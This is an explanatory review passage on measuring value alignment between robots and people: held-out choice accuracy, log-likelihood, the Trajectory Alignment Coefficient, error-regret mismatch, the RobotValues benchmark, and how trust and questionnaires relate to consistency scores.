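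In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) assume that people in a society largely agree on what each value means, such as which of two routes is safer, but disagree on how much each value matters. People compare trajectories on each value separately and then overall. From these comparisons, the algorithm learns a shared set of reward functions, one for each value, and several weight vectors, one for each cluster of like-minded people.

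They score the result by counting the pairs of trajectories that two sets of preferences put in a different order.

| Score | What it compares | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | The shared meaning of each value with each person's own view of it | No disagreements |
| Representativeness | Each person's overall preferences with those of their cluster | No disagreements |
| Conciseness | The two most similar clusters with each other | Many disagreements |

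Representativeness and conciseness trade off against each other. Giving everyone their own cluster would maximize representativeness, but conciseness would fall close to zero if any two people had similar preferences. This approach treats people's comparisons as their true values, so the experimenter doesn't need to know anyone's weights. But Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues evaluate the method on synthetic societies, so their results don't show how well real people fit into clusters.

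Representativeness is an average, so it can hide a badly served minority. A score of 0.95 could mean the robot gets 5% of comparisons wrong for everyone, or that it gets every comparison wrong for 5% of people. Experimenters should report the score for the worst-served people alongside the average. They should also check coherence before comparing weights. If one commander counts a device as inspected when a scout walks past it and another counts it only when a scout disarms it, a weight of 0.3 on devices means something different for each of them.

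### Whose values count as true

Bhat and colleagues contrast their study with the Scout Exploration Game and say their own task has no true reward function. The human and the robot each have a reward function, and neither is correct. They want to know what happens when the robot adopts the human's reward function and when it doesn't.

This view separates a robot's estimate of a person's values from the values the robot acts on, which a single consistency score can confuse. Suppose a person puts a weight of 0.4 on health, and a robot estimates this weight as exactly 0.4 but continues to act on its own weight of 0.8. One of the robots in the study works like this, using what it learns only to predict the human's behaviour and assess its own performance. An experimenter should score the robot's estimate to test whether it has understood someone, and the weights it plans with to test whether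 it will act on their priorities.

The values a robot acts on can differ from the human's for good reasons, such as an employer's rule that safety comes before speed. But even if the task has no true reward function, Bhat and colleagues' robots still have to estimate the human's weights, and those estimates can be right or wrong.

People may not even have definite weights before anyone asks. Keswani and colleagues cite research suggesting that people largely form their preferences while making decisions, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that judgements collected to train AI systems are more like survey answers than measurements of a stable quantity. If so, the wording, the options and the interface partly determine the "true" values, and an experimenter should measure them in more than one way. Bhat and colleagues' participants set a slider to state their priorities before every mission,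 then made 40 choices during it. Such data would let an experimenter score the robot against both the slider and weights fitted to the choices. A robot that matched only the fitted weights might have learned the person's habits under time pressure rather than their stated priorities.

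## Scoring against a person's choices when the true values are unknown

When a person's true weights are unknown, an experimenter can still test whether the robot's estimate predicts the person's choices. The person answers a set of questions, the robot learns from some of the answers, and the experimenter holds back the rest for testing. Testing on held-out answers matters because a robot can fit the answers it learned from, including the person's mistakes, without getting better at predicting new ones.

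### Accuracy and log-likelihood

Accuracy is the share of held-out choices in which the estimate gives more reward to the option the person picked. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half a correct answer, so a reward function that rates everything equally scores 50%, the same as guessing.

Log-likelihood also takes account of confidence. The noisy-choice model turns an estimate into a probability for each choice, and the log-likelihood adds up the natural logarithms of those probabilities:

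LL = ln P(choice 1) + ln P(choice 2) + ln P(choice 3) + …

The score is 0 if the estimate gives every observed choice a probability of 1, and negative otherwise. A coin flip adds −0.69 for each question. (If the robot has a belief spread over many value vectors, the experimenter first averages the probability of the whole set of answers over that belief.)

Suppose the commander is considering two plans besides the dash and the sweep. An inspection run scores 0.6 on time, 0.3 on exploration, 0.7 on devices and 0.1 on resources. A collection run scores 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9. One robot has inferred the hurried commander's weights, (0.6, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1), and another the bomb-wary commander's, (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1). The table gives the probability of each held-out choice at β = 5.

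| Held-out choice | Hurried estimate | Bomb-wary estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dash over sweep | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Inspection run over collection run | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Inspection run over dash | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Log-likelihood | −1.85 | −2.84 |

The two estimates have the same accuracy, but the hurried one has the better log-likelihood. The bomb-wary estimate gave a high probability to the wrong option for the first choice, which accounts for −2.44 of its total. Assigning 50% to each of the three choices would score −2.08, so by this measure the bomb-wary estimate does worse than chance, even though it predicted two of the three correctly.

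Unlike accuracy, log-likelihood depends on β. At β = 1, both estimates give less extreme probabilities, and their log-likelihoods are nearly equal, at −2.02 and −2.06. An experimenter should therefore fix β before looking at the held-out choices, or fit it to the answers used for learning.

### How the questions affect the score

Changing one question can reverse the result. In the next table, the second and third choices stay the same and only the first changes.

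| First choice | Accuracy: hurried, bomb-wary | Log-likelihood: hurried, bomb-wary |
|---|---|---|
| Dash over sweep | 2 of 3, 2 of 3 | −1.85, −2.84 |
| Inspection run over sweep | 2 of 3, 2 of 3 | −1.97, −1.50 |
| Sweep over collection run | 1 of 3, 3 of 3 | −2.31, −0.51 |

The person's answers are all consistent with weights of 0.6 on time, 0.05 on exploration, 0.35 on devices and 0 on resources. The hurried estimate is much closer to those weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 compared with 0.62 for the bomb-wary estimate. Yet in the last row, the hurried estimate predicts only one of the three answers correctly, while the bomb-wary estimate predicts all three. If the experimenter asked about all six pairs of plans, the hurried estimate would predict four answers correctly and the bomb-wary estimate three.

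More questions reduce the effect of luck. With 100 independent questions, an estimate whose long-run accuracy is 75% will usually score between about 67% and 83%. But adding questions of the same kind doesn't correct a biased selection. *Position* (2026) tests three reward models for robots on pairs of trajectories. The models put 72% to 77% of pairs in the right order on simple pick-and-place tasks, but only 52% to 62% on tool use. The overall score weights each task by its number of pairs, so adding pick-and-place pairs would raise it even if no model improved. An accuracy figure therefore needs a description of the questions used to measure it.

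### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for checking a reward function against a person's ranking of trajectories. The experimenter collects a varied set of trajectories for the person to rank, then ranks the same trajectories by return, which is the total reward with later steps counting for less. The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b between the two rankings. Unlike EPIC and STARC, it doesn't require the true reward function, only the person's ranking. It also works if the person has compared only some pairs of trajectories.

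One example is a car that can drive safely to its destination, stay parked or crash. The person ranks these outcomes along with a gamble that has a 90% chance of arriving safely and a 10% chance of crashing. If arriving safely is worth 10 and crashing is worth −50, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4.

| Option | Return | Rank by return | Likely human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10 | 1 | 1 |
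| 90% success, 10% crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Most people would rather stay parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of crashing. The reward function ranks that pair incorrectly and the other five correctly, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. To rank all six correctly, it would have to assign a crash a value below −90. If the person had ranked only the three certain outcomes, the coefficient would have been 1 and the experimenter would have missed the error.

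When there are no ties, the coefficient, like any tau, is accuracy on a different scale. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) uses the coefficient in a racing game and calculates it directly from the number of pairs in the right order. The coefficient's main advantage over plain accuracy is how it handles ties, but like accuracy, it depends on which questions are asked.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for trajectories that never end, multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to every step leaves the coefficient unchanged. If trajectories have different lengths, adding a constant can change the ranking, because 1 extra point per step adds more to the total for a 20-step trajectory than for a 5-step one. Potential shaping also leaves the coefficient unchanged, provided the trajectories in each comparison start from the same state or the same distribution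 of starting states. Otherwise, shaping can reverse the ranking of a pair.

The coefficient also relies on the person's preferences being transitive, meaning that a commander who prefers the dash to the sweep and the sweep to the collection run also prefers the dash to the collection run. If the commander instead prefers the collection run to the dash, the three preferences form a cycle, and any ranking by return must contradict at least one of them. The best possible coefficient is then (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33, and an experimenter who didn't check for cycles might blame the reward function for the low coefficient.

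*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses the coefficient to compare learned rewards with a simulator's own reward function rather than with a person's ranking. This tests the learning algorithm in cases where the true reward is known.

It isn't clear how many comparisons a reliable coefficient needs. Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 reward functions for a small grid world using 1,200 trajectories, then repeated the scoring with smaller sets. Scores from 12 trajectories, which make 66 pairs, had an average Kendall's tau of 0.83 with the original scores. With 25 trajectories, it was 0.93. In the racing game, the coefficient predicted which of two trained drivers would win a comparison at a rate well above chance only after about 100 preferences. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, supplied those preferences. It agreed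 with human judges 74% of the time, while the judges agreed with one another 79% of the time.

### Whether the coefficient helps people choose rewards

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 people who work with reinforcement learning. In the task, an agent in a grid world has to find food and water. The agent can't eat while thirsty, and its score is the number of steps it spends without hunger. Participants saw two reward functions at a time and chose the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. Each person made four choices with only the reward functions and the expert's ranking, four with the coefficient added, and four with both the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings added.

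| | Reward functions only | With coefficient | With coefficient and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the function that trained better agents | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Average workload, from 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time in seconds | 661 | 334 | 393 |

Each condition had 44 choices, so the first row means about 29 good choices without the coefficient and 41 with it, a rise of 41%. Muslimani and colleagues describe the drop in workload as a factor of 1.5. The differences in time weren't statistically significant and don't include the time an expert would need to produce the ranking.

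They also report that nine of the 11 participants (82%) preferred having the coefficient. The 82% combines votes for two of the three conditions, so random voting would have given about 67%.

The study's biggest limitation is that the researchers computed the "expert" ranking of trajectories from the number of steps without hunger instead of asking a person to rank them. They used the same measure to decide which reward function had trained better agents, so the coefficient participants saw was based on the measure that determined the correct answers. In most of the pairs, one function was also far better than the other, with average final scores such as 33 and 1. The study shows that practitioners find it hard to judge a reward function by reading it and that a relevant number helps, but not that a real expert's ranking, with its slips and omissions, would help as much.

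Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used human judgements in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. Another 11 practitioners then adjusted the eight weights of its reward function. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. The two groups had only six and five members, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. The p-value was 0.042 on a one-sided test, so the difference would probably not have been significant at the usual 5% level on a two-sided test. The result is encouraging, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

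The 2026 paper also trains reward functions to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient instead of log-likelihood, the usual objective. Under log-likelihood, one confident mistake can outweigh several good predictions, as it did for the bomb-wary estimate. The smooth coefficient limits how much any one choice can count.

In a racing game, Muslimani and colleagues used log-likelihood and the smooth coefficient to learn a weight for progress along the track from 1,429 comparisons of lap times. Log-likelihood gave a weight of 0.5, because gradients from the comparisons that the reward couldn't fit cancelled the gradients from the rest. The smooth coefficient gave 7.0 and produced faster drivers, which took 271 seconds a lap instead of 278. It makes sense to limit the influence of comparisons the reward can't fit if they are mistakes, but the experimenter should investigate them if they come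 from a goal missing from the list.

### Why a good test score can still lead to bad behaviour

A robot looks for the plan with the highest inferred reward rather than acting on a random sample of its predictions, and this search favours plans that the estimate overrates. Suppose a commander ranks 100 plans, and the robot's ranking is identical except that it puts the worst plan first. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are in the wrong order, so the robot's accuracy is 98% and its rank correlation (Kendall's tau) is 0.96, but it will propose the worst plan every time.

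Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this combination of low test error and high regret an error-regret mismatch. They trace it mainly to a change in the data, because optimisation leads the policy into situations that the test rarely or never included. They find similar problems even with regularisation, which penalises a new policy for moving too far from an earlier one. Developers commonly use regularisation when they train language models on human feedback.

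They also prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret, even in the worst case. However, for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distribution still allows high regret, so how low the error must be depends on what the test data cover.

The simplest case is a robot that picks one plan from a fixed list. Let the test error be the average absolute difference between the inferred and true rewards, and let p be the share of the test data devoted to the least-tested plan. To choose a worse plan over the best one, the robot must overrate the worse plan, underrate the best one, or both, and these two mistakes must add up to at least the regret. Each mistake makes up at least a share p of the average, so

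regret ≤ test error / p

If the test error is 0.001 and every plan makes up at least 1% of the data, regret can't exceed 0.1. If the rarest plan makes up only 0.01% of the data, the limit rises to 10, which is useless when rewards run from 0 to 1. The guarantee also concerns errors in the rewards, which held-out choices measure only indirectly.

Work on language models supports the same conclusion. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), two versions of a reward model performed similarly on tests of human preferences, but the larger one was notably better for training. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), accuracy can mislead when the test examples differ substantially from what the system produces during training.

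An experimenter can reduce this problem by having the robot plan with its estimate and adding its highest-ranked plans to the test, where the person compares them with alternatives. In the example of the 100 plans, one comparison with the robot's top-ranked plan would expose the mistake. If the robot learns from the answer, its top-ranked plan may change, so the experimenter has to test again.

### Choosing between values: RobotValues

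*RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tests robot planners on conflicts between values. Its benchmark has 8,707 generated images of household scenes, each with several actions a robot could take. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching in tears. The robot could put safety first by mopping the floor or put her feelings first by comforting her.

Han and colleagues tested ten vision-language models used in robotics. In the first task, a model picks whichever action it considers most appropriate. They sort the actions under ten norms, including safety, privacy, efficiency and honesty, and estimate a weight for each norm from the model's choices:

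P(norm i over norm j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

This is the noisy-choice model in another form, where each w is the exponential of β times a reward. The result resembles a value vector but describes the model's priorities rather than a person's. The models tended to favour safety and accommodating people's routines over privacy and protecting sensitive information.

In the second task, the prompt specifies which norm to prioritise, and the model is correct if it picks an action labelled with that norm.

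| Requested norm | Accuracy across the ten models | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the model's default choice | 65% to 80% | About 35% |
| Different from its default choice | 13% to 25% | About 20% |

When the request conflicted with the default, six of the ten models did worse than random choice. The instruction may still have had an effect, because a model that always repeated its default would score 0% on these questions. A more useful baseline would be how often a model changes its answer when someone simply asks it again.

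Failure to recognise the norms explains only part of the problem. Even when models correctly identified which norm an action served, their accuracy on conflicting requests was only 16% to 29%. Training on the benchmark raised one small model's accuracy on conflicting requests from 18% to 78%. On a separate test built on a different list of values, its accuracy rose only from 48% to 54%, so much of what it learned may be specific to the benchmark.

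These scores are weak evidence of whether a robot can infer anyone's values, because the prompt states the priority. They measure whether a model acts on a priority it has been given. Language models also supplied the correct answers. They wrote the scenes, predicted how the people in them would react, and labelled the actions. Two of the researchers checked samples of about 100 at each of four stages, but a high score still means agreement with those labels, which may differ from what a particular household wants. Most of the models tested are small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and Han and colleagues left out general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

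To turn this into a test of inferred values, an experimenter could have a person choose the robot's action in some scenes and see whether the robot predicts that person's choices in others. It would still be useful to score scenes where the person's choice matches the robot's default separately from scenes where it conflicts. Suppose the defaults match the person's choices in 70% of the held-out scenes. If the robot predicts 95% of those choices correctly but only 28% of the rest, its overall accuracy is about 75%, just 5 percentage points more than if it had always predicted its default.

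## Consistency scores, trust and what people believe about the robot

People working with a robot judge what it values and how far to trust it from what it does and how it explains itself, since they never see its consistency score. Researchers can measure both judgments with a few questions, without knowing anyone's true weights, but in the studies so far the answers often don't rise and fall with the consistency score.

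### What commanders thought the scouts valued

In the Scout Exploration Game, Yuan and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare commanders' slider estimates of the scouts' values with the scouts' actual weights. A commander could therefore get a perfect score by estimating those weights accurately, even if they did not match the commander's own values.

| Comparison | t | p |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal only, start to end of game | 0.29 | 0.776 |
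| Brief explanation, start to end | 3.27 | 0.002 |
| Full explanation, start to end | 2.81 | 0.007 |
| Full explanation against proposal only, at the end | 5.09 | < 0.001 |
| Full explanation against brief, at the end | 2.20 | 0.031 |
| Brief explanation against proposal only, at the end | 2.27 | 0.026 |

The three groups differed from the halfway point onwards (p ≤ 0.001 at each check). Commanders with full explanations stopped improving at about that point, and those with brief ones about three quarters through. At the end, commanders with full explanations were about 1.1 standard deviations ahead of those with none, a large and secure difference. The other two differences between groups were about half a standard deviation each, and neither would pass the stricter threshold of 0.017 that statisticians often use for three comparisons.

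Yuan and colleagues had the scouts propose their best current plan partly to show commanders what the scouts believed. Commanders in the proposal-only group saw about 46 of these proposals, but their estimates didn't improve, which counts against this design choice.

The differences between groups might also arise because commanders copied the assigned weights, which stay on their screens, onto the sliders. A commander who did this would get the same tau as the scouts did. Since the scouts learned more in the groups with explanations, copying alone would make those commanders seem to understand the scouts better. The timing suggests that copying isn't the full explanation, because the scouts' scores already differed clearly between groups a quarter of the way through, whereas Yuan and colleagues report differences in the commanders' estimates only from halfway. But some commanders could have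 started copying later, once they assumed that the scouts had learned. Checking whether each slider answer was closer to the scouts' weights or to the assigned ones would help to settle this.

### Trust when the scouts can't fail

Every five rounds, or about three times a game, participants also said how confident they were in the scouts and how likely they thought the scouts' actions were to cause harm. Yuan and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the groups, even though the scouts' average tau ranged from 0.2 to 0.5. The article's main text doesn't report average trust, so readers can't tell how similar the groups were. With 45 people per group, comparing two groups would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation about a third of the time.

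Yuan and colleagues suggest that trust also depends on a robot's social intelligence, which people may not be able to judge in one short game. They also point out that the scouts always reach the destination and are unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake. The second explanation seems stronger, because the mission still succeeds when a commander's scouts ignore the gold, and misjudged priorities do little more than reduce the points shown on a panel.

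### When a wrong recommendation gets someone hurt

Bhat and colleagues studied a higher-stakes task, in which a person searches a town site by site and a robot recommends either going straight in or sending an armoured robot first. A person who goes in unprotected loses health if there is a threat inside, while sending the armoured robot takes extra time whether or not there is a threat.

They began with a simulation, in which each loss costs 10 points multiplied by the person's weight on health or time. After every site, the simulated person checks whether the recommendation turned out at least as well as the alternative, judged by their own weights. Average trust after a number of sites is

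trust = (α₀ + v₁·successes) / (α₀ + β₀ + v₁·successes + v₂·failures)

where α₀ and β₀ set the starting level, and v₁ and v₂ set how strongly each success and failure counts.

Trust fell most when a cautious person worked with a risk-taking robot, or the reverse, and mainly when threats were common. At a low threat level, even a robot with the wrong weights could keep the person's trust. When the person and robot were both extremely cautious, trust generally ended low even though their weights matched.

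A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a very cautious person gives health a weight of 0.95 and time a weight of 0.05, and a scan shows a 10% chance of a threat. Sending the armoured robot brings a certain penalty of 0.5, while going in unprotected brings a 10% chance of a 9.5 penalty, or 0.95 on average. A robot with the same weights correctly recommends protection. But nine times out of ten there is no threat, so the person sees a delay that achieved nothing and counts the recommendation as a failure. The next table gives this person's trust after 40 sites if α₀ and β₀ are 5 and v₁ and v₂ are 1.

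| Robot | Threats at 30% of sites | Threats at 70% of sites |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, always recommends protection | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Cares mostly about time, never recommends protection | 0.66 | 0.34 |

When threats are rare, this person trusts the robot with the wrong weights about twice as much as the one that shares their values exactly, so an experimenter who used trust as a consistency score would pick the wrong robot.

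The simulation shows what follows if people judge advice by how it turns out, but it can't show that they do. The link between weights and trust is also partly built into the simulation, because the simulated person uses their own weights to decide whether each recommendation succeeded.

### Adapting to real people

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested the same task on 54 students in two experiments. Each student played three missions of 40 sites, with a different robot each time. One robot assumed that the student shared its weights. Another learned the student's weights but used them only to predict the student's behaviour and trust, and continued to act on its own weights. The third, adaptive robot learned the student's weights and acted on them.

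The robots inferred the weight on health from the student's choices, using Bayes' rule and the trust model described earlier, in which people sometimes follow advice just because they trust it. Students set a slider before each mission, and the experimenters used it to calculate how well the team performed by the student's own priorities.

In the first experiment, the robots started with a good guess, based on earlier data from similar students, who mostly favoured health. In the second, they started by treating every possible weight as equally likely.

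| | Assumes shared weights | Learns, doesn't adapt | Adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good initial guess (30 people)** | | | |
| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on the robot, from 1 to 7 | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **No initial guess (24 people)** | | | |
| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
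| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the robot, from 1 to 7 | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

When the robot started with a good guess, adapting made no significant difference to trust, and students were less willing to rely on the adaptive robot than on the one that assumed shared weights (p = 0.012). Bhat and colleagues suggest that even small changes in the robot's weights may have made it seem unpredictable. Without a good initial guess, the adaptive robot did significantly better on trust, agreement and reliance. Students also found working with it less frustrating and thought they had performed better, although measured performance didn't differ significantly in either experiment.

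The benefit in the second experiment depends on which robots the adaptive robot was compared with. In an earlier version of the study with 12 students, Bhat and colleagues also used the uniform starting distribution to set the fixed weights of the other two robots. If they did the same with the 24 students, those robots weighted health and time equally, while most people cared more about health. The trust gain would then show that people distrust a robot that undervalues their safety, and a single better-chosen set of weights for everyone might have fixed that. The robot that assumed shared weights in the first experiment had a higher trust score (0.73) than the adaptive robot in the second (0.65), though the participants were different.

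The three publications also provide less independent evidence than they seem to. The chapter with the simulation reports the same results, for the same number of people, as the experiment with no initial guess, and the 12-student study looks like an early stage of that experiment. According to the chapter, 23 of the 40 sites contained threats, so the simulation's prediction that mismatched weights do little harm when threats are rare remains untested on people.

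These experiments compare kinds of robot, but they don't relate trust to the distance between each robot's weights and each student's. The students' slider settings would make that possible. Because each student did three missions, the experimenters could check whether students most trusted the robot whose weights were closest to their own.

### Measuring how well people understand a reward function

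Yuan and colleagues' sliders test whether people know a robot's weights, but not whether they can predict what the robot will do with them. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposes four tests that cover both.

| Test | What the person does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | Describes in their own words what the robot considers and what matters more | Overlap with the robot's features and their order |
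| Feature selection | Picks the robot's features from a longer list and gives them weights | Overlap, calculated the same way |
| Preference | Picks the trajectory that is best by the robot's reward function | Share of correct answers |
| Best demonstration | Shows what they think the robot would ideally do | 1 minus relative regret |

The overlap score treats each feature and each comparison between two features as one item. It divides the number of items shared by the person's and the robot's lists by the number of distinct items across both lists. With four goals and no ties, the robot's list has 10 items, made up of the four goals and six comparisons. Someone who names all four goals but gets two comparisons wrong shares 8 items out of 12 and scores 0.67, where tau would be 0.33. Someone who reverses the whole order still scores 0.25 for naming the goals, where tau would be −1.

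The demonstration score is the relative reward used to judge robots, except that the person makes the plan and the robot's weights are used to score it.

Sanneman and Shah proposed adding the first two scores to measure how well people know the features, the last two to measure how well they know the behaviour, and all four to give an overall total. Later work supports keeping the feature and behaviour measures separate. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) tested four metrics of how closely a person's reward function matches a robot's. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together, found one component reflecting how similar the features and weights are and another reflecting how similar the resulting behaviour is. This is the same division as the one between cosine and regret, and an overall total would hide it.

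More information doesn't always help. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that when reward functions had more features, people understood them less well and found them more work. Showing people the reward function directly was effective at every level of complexity, but giving them all or nearly all of the information was associated with a higher workload. Summaries that combine several features into a broader concept were the next most effective for understanding, and were associated with a lower workload when there were many features. Yuan and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since full explanations improved commanders' understanding but lengthened the game.

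### Asking people whether a system shares their values

An experimenter could also ask people directly whether a system seems aligned with them. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) provides a 13-item questionnaire for this. Eight items, such as "can put itself in my shoes", measure whether the system seems to understand what matters to the person. The other five, such as "led me away from what I wanted" (which counts against the system), measure whether its actions reflect those values.

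Among 225 people, the two parts correlated with a standard trust questionnaire at 0.60 and 0.64. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, the more trusting of two randomly chosen people would also report better alignment about 70% of the time. Trust is therefore only a rough guide even to perceived alignment, though both were measured in the same sitting. Hegemann and colleagues similarly argue that people can trust an agent and work well with it while it pursues outcomes they wouldn't endorse.

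The questionnaire may also measure competence. In one test, a travel assistant planned a trip to London, Ontario, instead of London, England, and ignored the request to keep costs down. Someone who gave it a low score could be objecting to its priorities or to its mistake about the destination. The five items about actions correlated more strongly with the reliability and competence part of the trust questionnaire (0.67) than with any other part.

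It's also unclear whether the questionnaire measures two things. All eight items about understanding are worded positively and all five about actions are worded negatively, so the split could partly reflect how people respond to negative wording. Hegemann and colleagues dropped the only positively worded item about actions because it fitted poorly with the rest.

### Whether trust can replace a consistency score

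The studies disagree about trust partly because they put people in different positions and mean different things by alignment.

| | Yuan and colleagues | Bhat and colleagues | Hegemann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's role | Approves or refuses the scouts' routes | Receives advice and decides | Watches or reads about a system |
| Cost of a mismatch | Lower score, but the mission succeeds | Lost health or time | None for the participant |
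| Alignment means | Inferred weights rank the goals as the assigned weights do | The robot acts on weights learned from the person's choices | The person says the system shares their values |
| Result for trust | No difference found between groups | Higher with adaptation, but only without a good initial guess | Correlates with perceived alignment at about 0.6 |

People seem to lose trust over a mismatch when they can see its consequences and care about them. A large drop in trust is therefore a reason to check a robot's weights, though an unlucky run of outcomes could cause the same drop. High trust is weaker evidence of a match, because it may only mean that the task is safe or that the robot's mistakes haven't mattered yet.

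Perceived alignment is more relevant to the question, but none of these studies compares it with a consistency score. People can judge only the behaviour they have seen, so a robot with the wrong weights may look aligned whenever those weights produce the right plan. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* concludes that researchers don't yet understand well how to assess alignment while people and systems keep interacting.

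When the true weights are unknown, held-out choices are a better substitute than either questionnaire because they test the robot's estimate against decisions the person actually made. Trust and perceived alignment are still worth measuring because they show, for example, whether someone is likely to follow good advice or notice bad advice. An experimenter could test how closely these two measures track a consistency score by giving people robots whose weights differ from their own by known amounts, and separately varying how often a wrong recommendation does visible harm.
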